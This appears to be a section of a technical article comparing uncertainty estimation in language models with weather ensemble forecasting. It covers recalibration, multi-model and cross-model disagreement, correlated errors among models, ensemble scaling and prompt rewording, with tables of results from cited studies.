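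*Baszta* (2026) describes a larger failure, in a classifier that detects several kinds of harmful Polish text. The authors fitted corrections on data similar to the training data and applied them to a different collection. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.18 without correction and only 0.22 with either Platt scaling or isotonic regression. Fitting temperatures and decision thresholds on 172 examples from the new collection raised the score to 0.70 on the remaining 348. This result supports refitting, because the temperatures were fitted to the new collection, although the authors describe it as temperature scaling that transfers. The classifier also gives one score per category, unlike an ensemble of sampled answers.

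A score's ranking of answers seems to transfer between models better than its probabilities do. When Althoubi applied a score fitted on one model family to another, the AUROC barely changed but the calibration error more than tripled. A user who moves to a new model may therefore be able to keep the old ranking method but should recalibrate the probabilities.

Weather forecasters reduce this problem by constantly refitting the correction. For the pressure forecasts, Gneiting and colleagues found that using fewer than 30 days of past errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Forecasts slowly got worse as the period grew beyond 45 days, probably because the biases changed with the season. New observations arrive every day at no extra cost to the forecaster, whereas a language model's user usually has to pay someone to mark answers.

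Fairly few marked answers may be enough to correct the scale. In the mathematics study, 50 examples reduced calibration error substantially. Testing whether the slope is zero takes more marked answers. If agreement has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the model is right about half the time, the standard error of β is about 0.35 with 50 questions and 0.11 with 500. With 50 questions, a user could easily fail to distinguish the slope of 0.75 in the earlier example from zero.

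### When better spread makes a worse forecast

A correction can also improve a diagnostic while making the forecast worse. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024), in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, use a formula for the expected CRPS of an unbiased ensemble with roughly normal errors:

CRPS = (ε / √π) × (√(2 + 2r²) − r)

where ε is the root mean square error of the ensemble mean and r is spread divided by error. The score is best when r is 1. It is 8% worse when the spread is half the error and 16% worse when it is double, but only 0.3% worse when r is 0.9. The score is also proportional to ε. A change that raises r from 0.9 to 1 but increases the error by 1% would therefore make the forecast worse, even though the spread now matches the error exactly.

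Roberts and Leutbecher describe a subtler conflict in long-range forecasting, where centres report departures from the average of past forecasts for the same date. With a five-year record, a centre may calculate each year's departure from the average of only the other four. The uncertainty in that average makes a perfect ensemble's error about 12% larger than its spread. A forecaster can adjust the ratio of the two to allow for this, but the published forecasts still contain the extra error. Settings that optimise the adjusted ratio are therefore not the best by other measures of skill, although the loss in idealised tests was below 0.5%.

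Dirkson and Buehner warn of larger losses when forecasters add spread to members that already vary too much over the season. Roberts and Leutbecher's correction avoids this by adjusting two quantities together. It multiplies the ensemble mean's departure from the long-run average by one number, κ, and each member's distance from the ensemble mean by another, λ. They choose κ and λ so that the members' total variance matches the truth's and the spread matches the error. For an ensemble with twice the truth's standard deviation, as in Dirkson and Buehner's case, both numbers would be one half, which is the remedy Dirkson and Buehner recommend.

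Lamb and colleagues' results on SQuAD show a similar conflict in language models. Agreement among Llama's answers was already well calibrated, and fitting the temperature raised its Brier score, where lower is better, to 0.067 from 0.051 or 0.056 (at the settings labelled 1.0 and 0.5). The AUROC of several confidence measures nevertheless improved. The fit adjusts the probabilities of tokens in the known answers, which doesn't necessarily make agreement match the frequency of right answers. On a test where the model is right about 95% of the time, extra disagreement can help to identify the few errors while making the stated confidence too low. A user who wants to identify errors and also have calibrated confidence could sample at the fitted temperature and then apply Platt scaling to the agreement, using a separate set of marked questions.

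## Do other models or reworded prompts make a better ensemble than repeated samples?

Recalibration cannot expose errors on which all samples agree. Exposing them requires an ensemble that varies something other than the random choice of tokens. Weather centres have the same problem when all their ensemble members run on one model, and some combine several models. A language model's user can also combine models, or can keep one model and reword the question.

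### How different biases turn into spread

Suppose one weather model is 3 °C too warm and another is 1 °C too warm. For m models with biases b₁ to bₘ and average bias b̄, the average squared bias splits into two parts:

(1/m) Σ bᵢ² = b̄² + (1/m) Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²

Here 5 = 4 + 1. Only the last term adds to the variance of the combined ensemble, so a fifth of the average squared bias appears as spread. If the second model were 1 °C too cold instead, the split would be 5 = 1 + 4, so four-fifths would appear as spread, and the bias of the combined mean would drop from 2 °C to 1 °C. Adding models therefore helps to the extent that their errors differ.

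Ziehmann (2000), in *Comparison of a single-model EPS with a multi-model ensemble*, observed that ensemble research had focused on how to perturb the starting state, although the models' physics also cause errors. Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer (2005), in *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting*, attributed the gains from combining models to the models' independence and skill.

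The skill of the models in an ensemble matters as much as their independence. *Comparing TIGGE multi-model forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2012) used an archive of ensemble forecasts from weather centres around the world. For temperatures near the ground and about 1.5 km up, outside the tropics, pooling nine centres' ensembles did not improve on ECMWF's alone, but pooling only the four best, from Canada, the US, Britain and ECMWF, did. When ECMWF's ensemble was left out, the combination was no better than ECMWF's alone.

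*Evaluation of 'GLAMEPS'* reports a more favourable result for a European short-range system. Its 52 members from four models beat ECMWF's 51-member ensemble over seven weeks in the winter of 2008, partly because its grid was finer. Combined uncorrected ensembles generally beat the best single-model ensemble of the same size, except when one model was considerably better than the others.

In weather forecasting, recalibrating one model's ensemble can replace combining several models. *Comparing TIGGE multi-model forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts* found that ECMWF's ensemble did at least as well as a combination of ensembles from four forecasting centres, once forecasts for past dates had been used to correct its systematic errors and spread. A language model's mistakes about metals and moons don't follow a systematic pattern that could be corrected this way, so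 a second model may help its user more than it would help a forecaster.

### Disagreement within and between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, split a model's disagreement into two parts:

within-model = 1 − average similarity between two of the model's own answers

total = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and other models' answers

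between-model = total − within-model

Suppose a model always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Three other models always answer Canberra, and a fourth always answers Sydney. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers 0, the within-model part is 0, so repeated sampling alone would show no uncertainty. The total is 0.75 because three of the four other models give a different answer.

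Unlike a variance, the between-model part can be negative. If the model answered Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, while the others always answered Canberra, the within-model part would be 0.48 and the total 0.40, so the between-model part would be −0.08. The within-model term cancels when the two parts are added, so the total measures how much one model's answers differ from the other models'.

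Hamidieh and colleagues tested these scores on five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. They used the first 100 questions or texts from each of ten tasks and measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the answers. The total score used two answers from each of the five models, and the within-model score used ten from one model, so both used ten samples. The table shows each score's AUROC, averaged over the five models, for eight of the tasks.

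| Task | Within-model | Total | Errors per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 29–42 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 3–7 |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 3–9 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.73 | 40–63 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 35–50 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 31–65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 55–70 |
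| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.56 | 20–35 |

HotpotQA provides the best evidence of a large gain, because the CoQA and translation results depend on only a few errors per model. With all models and tasks pooled, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75. On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the advantage over repeated sampling may come from the decoding settings (a temperature of 0.7 and a nucleus sampling threshold of 0.9), which tend to make a tuned model's samples more alike.

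The method helped least on TruthfulQA, QASPER and GSM8K. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that when a question has several valid answers, or one answer can take many forms, models can give different answers without any being wrong. The total score did worse than the within-model score in eight of the 50 model-task combinations, five of them with Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, where Llama was the most accurate of the five models, using the total lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. As with GLAMEPS, comparing a strong model with weaker ones can make its results worse.

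A user can't avoid this by favouring the model whose answers agree most, because in Ding's small check of three Claude models, the most consistent one was not the most accurate.

### What the extra models add to abstention

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested withholding the models' most doubtful answers. When they withheld a fifth of the answers on HotpotQA, 69.2% of the rest were right if the total score determined which to withhold, and 66.2% if the within-model score did. That 3-point gain was the largest among the ten tasks. The largest loss was on TruthfulQA, where the total score did 2 points worse than the within-model score. The average difference across the tasks was less than 1 point.

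The average error rate along the risk-coverage curve fell on all ten tasks, including from 0.304 to 0.206 on HotpotQA. This average includes cases where users keep only a few answers, so the larger improvement suggests that other models are most useful for checking the answers that already look safest.

Hamidieh and colleagues found direct support for this when they pooled the tasks and examined the 5% of answers with the least within-model disagreement. In this group, between-model disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The gap narrowed as within-model disagreement rose. Some of the difference may come from mixing tasks, because a task with many errors and many acceptable wordings would raise between-model disagreement among the wrong answers. Even so, the result is a reason not to consult a second model only when the first model's samples disagree,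 as some earlier methods did to save computation.

### When different models make the same mistake

If every model in the group answers Sydney, the total is zero and the error goes undetected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models from a set of more than 350. They counted how often both models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

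| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The figures for Hugging Face are lower because most of its questions have ten options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those similarities. On HELM, agreement was about 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher.

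Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even independent models would choose them more often. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong. All 37 gave the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 agreed on each of six others. Some of this agreement was due to flaws in the test.

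Errors in a test's answer key inflate measured agreement on wrong answers most for accurate models. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 30% of questions, two strong models are both wrong on 5%, and each pair gives the same wrong answer on half of those questions. On another 3% of questions, all four models answer correctly but the key marks them wrong. The measured agreement on errors is then 18/33, or 55%, for the weak pair and 5.5/8, or 69%, for the strong pair. Faulty keys could therefore explain part of the rise in shared errors as models become more accurate.

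Shared errors still greatly weaken the case for treating models as independent voters. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and random, both would be wrong on 4% of questions, and only 2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If instead both were wrong on 12% of questions, and chose the same wrong option on 60% of those, as models do on HELM, 9% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong.

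A second model is still useful, because when two models were both wrong, their answers differed 40% of the time on HELM and 58% on Hugging Face. Repeated samples from one model would expose few of these errors if the model kept giving the same answer. Shared errors also affect grading. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own.

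### Separately trained copies of one model

Developers can also make an ensemble by training the same kind of model several times from different random starting points. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much such copies differ in their predictions of the next piece of text. They split the loss that a better model could avoid in the same way as the squared bias above:

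average avoidable loss of the members = spread + avoidable loss of the pooled prediction

The spread among the members' predictions, visible as disagreement, is the improvement from pooling them. Disagreement cannot reveal the error that remains after pooling, which includes errors that all the copies share, such as those due to the model's limited size.

Spread shrank slowly as the models grew, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the model family. Making a model ten times larger reduces the spread by roughly 17–37%. The rest of the avoidable loss, which the spread doesn't show, shrank faster. For one family trained on web text, the fitted exponents were 0.162 for the spread and 0.240 for the rest, so a tenfold increase in size lowers the spread by 31% and the rest by 42%. If the spread was 20% of the avoidable loss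 before that increase, it would be 23% afterwards.

Larger copies disagree less, but their disagreement accounts for a larger share of their error. The size of that share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text would be even to a perfect model. In most comparisons, a single larger model trained with the same resources as the ensemble had a lower loss. The tests measured how well models predict text, and the figures may differ when measuring whether models answer questions correctly.

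Training several large models costs a great deal, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested cheaper substitutes on small models that read text byte by byte. In late branching, the copies share the first part of their training and then continue separately. With a share s of the training in common, the fraction of spread lost was about

0.857 × s^0.445

Models that share the first tenth of their training lose 31% of the spread, and models that share the first half lose 63%. Extrapolating to nine-tenths gives a loss of 82%. Most of the spread therefore comes from the early part of training.

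Another substitute, LoRA, leaves the shared model's weights fixed and trains only small added components. LoRA copies of a model five-eighths of the way through training had a quarter to a half of the spread of copies whose weights could all change. Branching from a shared model also reduces spread, so the LoRA copies keep roughly 8–15% of the spread among independent models. Rewarding the copies for disagreeing during training increased their spread but made each copy worse, and pooling them recovered only slightly more than that loss.

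Repeated samples from one model share all of its training, so none of their spread comes from differences in training. Models from different developers are probably a better choice than several fine-tuned versions of one open model, which, like late branches, share most of their training. Kim and colleagues' finding about shared architectures also supports this choice.

### Rewording the question

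Rewording a prompt is the closest counterpart to perturbing the starting state of a weather forecast, because the model stays the same and its input changes slightly. But weather perturbations represent uncertainty about the real atmosphere, whereas the user knows exactly what the question was. If "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister?" and "Who was Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" produce different answers, the model's answer depends on wording that should make no difference. Wang and Zhang describe such changes to a prompt as adding information about gaps in the model's knowledge, which repeated sampling mostly leaves out.

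*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets. The table gives the AUROC of a score based on how widely the answers varied in meaning, always with 12 answers per question.

| Model | Questions | One wording, 12 answers | Six wordings, two answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
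| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 7B, base version | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 7B, base version | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, one answer to each of six wordings gave an AUROC of 0.849, better than 12 answers to one wording. Rewording made almost no difference for the base model. Its repeated samples were more informative than the chat model's answers to any mix of wordings, which fits the evidence that training after pretraining causes most of the loss of calibration.

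Cox and colleagues also conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording, because differences between wordings made up a larger share of its total variation (38% against 34% on TriviaQA, with two wordings and six answers to each). This is weaker evidence than the AUROCs, since the formula for that share assigns 50% to any question on which all the answers match. A model whose answers all match more often can therefore look more sensitive to wording.

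Plain resampling did better than paraphrasing in a larger and newer test. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested 16 models on six benchmarks. They also tested their own method, which puts an irrelevant sentence on a related topic before the question and measures how far such sentences shift the distribution of answers. For example, they put a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The table shows average AUROCs.

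| Benchmark | Repeated samples | Paraphrases | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU statistics questions | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

Paraphrasing was slightly worse than resampling on all six. Wu and colleagues blame paraphrases that change the meaning of the question. Such paraphrases may also explain why Cox and colleagues found the opposite, because their single-wording baseline used a randomly chosen paraphrase instead of the original question. If that paraphrase changed the meaning, all the samples could agree on an answer to the wrong question. Using six paraphrases would limit this harm, which may account for part of the gain they measured.

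The added sentences did better than resampling everywhere, by 0.015 to 0.079. However, the method uses 30 answers with the added sentences as well as 30 without. A model that guessed at random in both conditions should also look reliable, because its answers would show no real shift. In practice, two sets of only 30 guesses will differ by chance, so the score may partly measure ordinary disagreement among samples. Adding sentences is a promising way to perturb a prompt, but the comparison does not isolate how much the perturbation contributes.

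The benefit of any perturbation also depends on how much the samples already vary. For example, most of the advantage of Song and colleagues' rewording method over semantic entropy disappeared as the temperature rose. Many errors persist when the prompt is reworded, such as the consistent errors in the finance tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Varied prompts and majority votes

Varied prompts might also improve the answers themselves. Nitarach divided eight attempts at each olympiad problem among four strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. Three such mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38 out of 50, while 21 runs with one prompt averaged 39.3. Nitarach concludes that more variety makes performance worse, but the single-prompt runs ranged from 34 to 42, so three scores this close to their average don't show whether variety helps or hurts.

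Varied prompts seem to help when only one sample has to be right. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini different strategies for programming problems and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The best result with varied prompts was 2.6% higher than the best from repeated sampling at any temperature tested. A programmer can run all 100 programs and keep one that works, but a right answer that appears only a few times still loses a majority vote.
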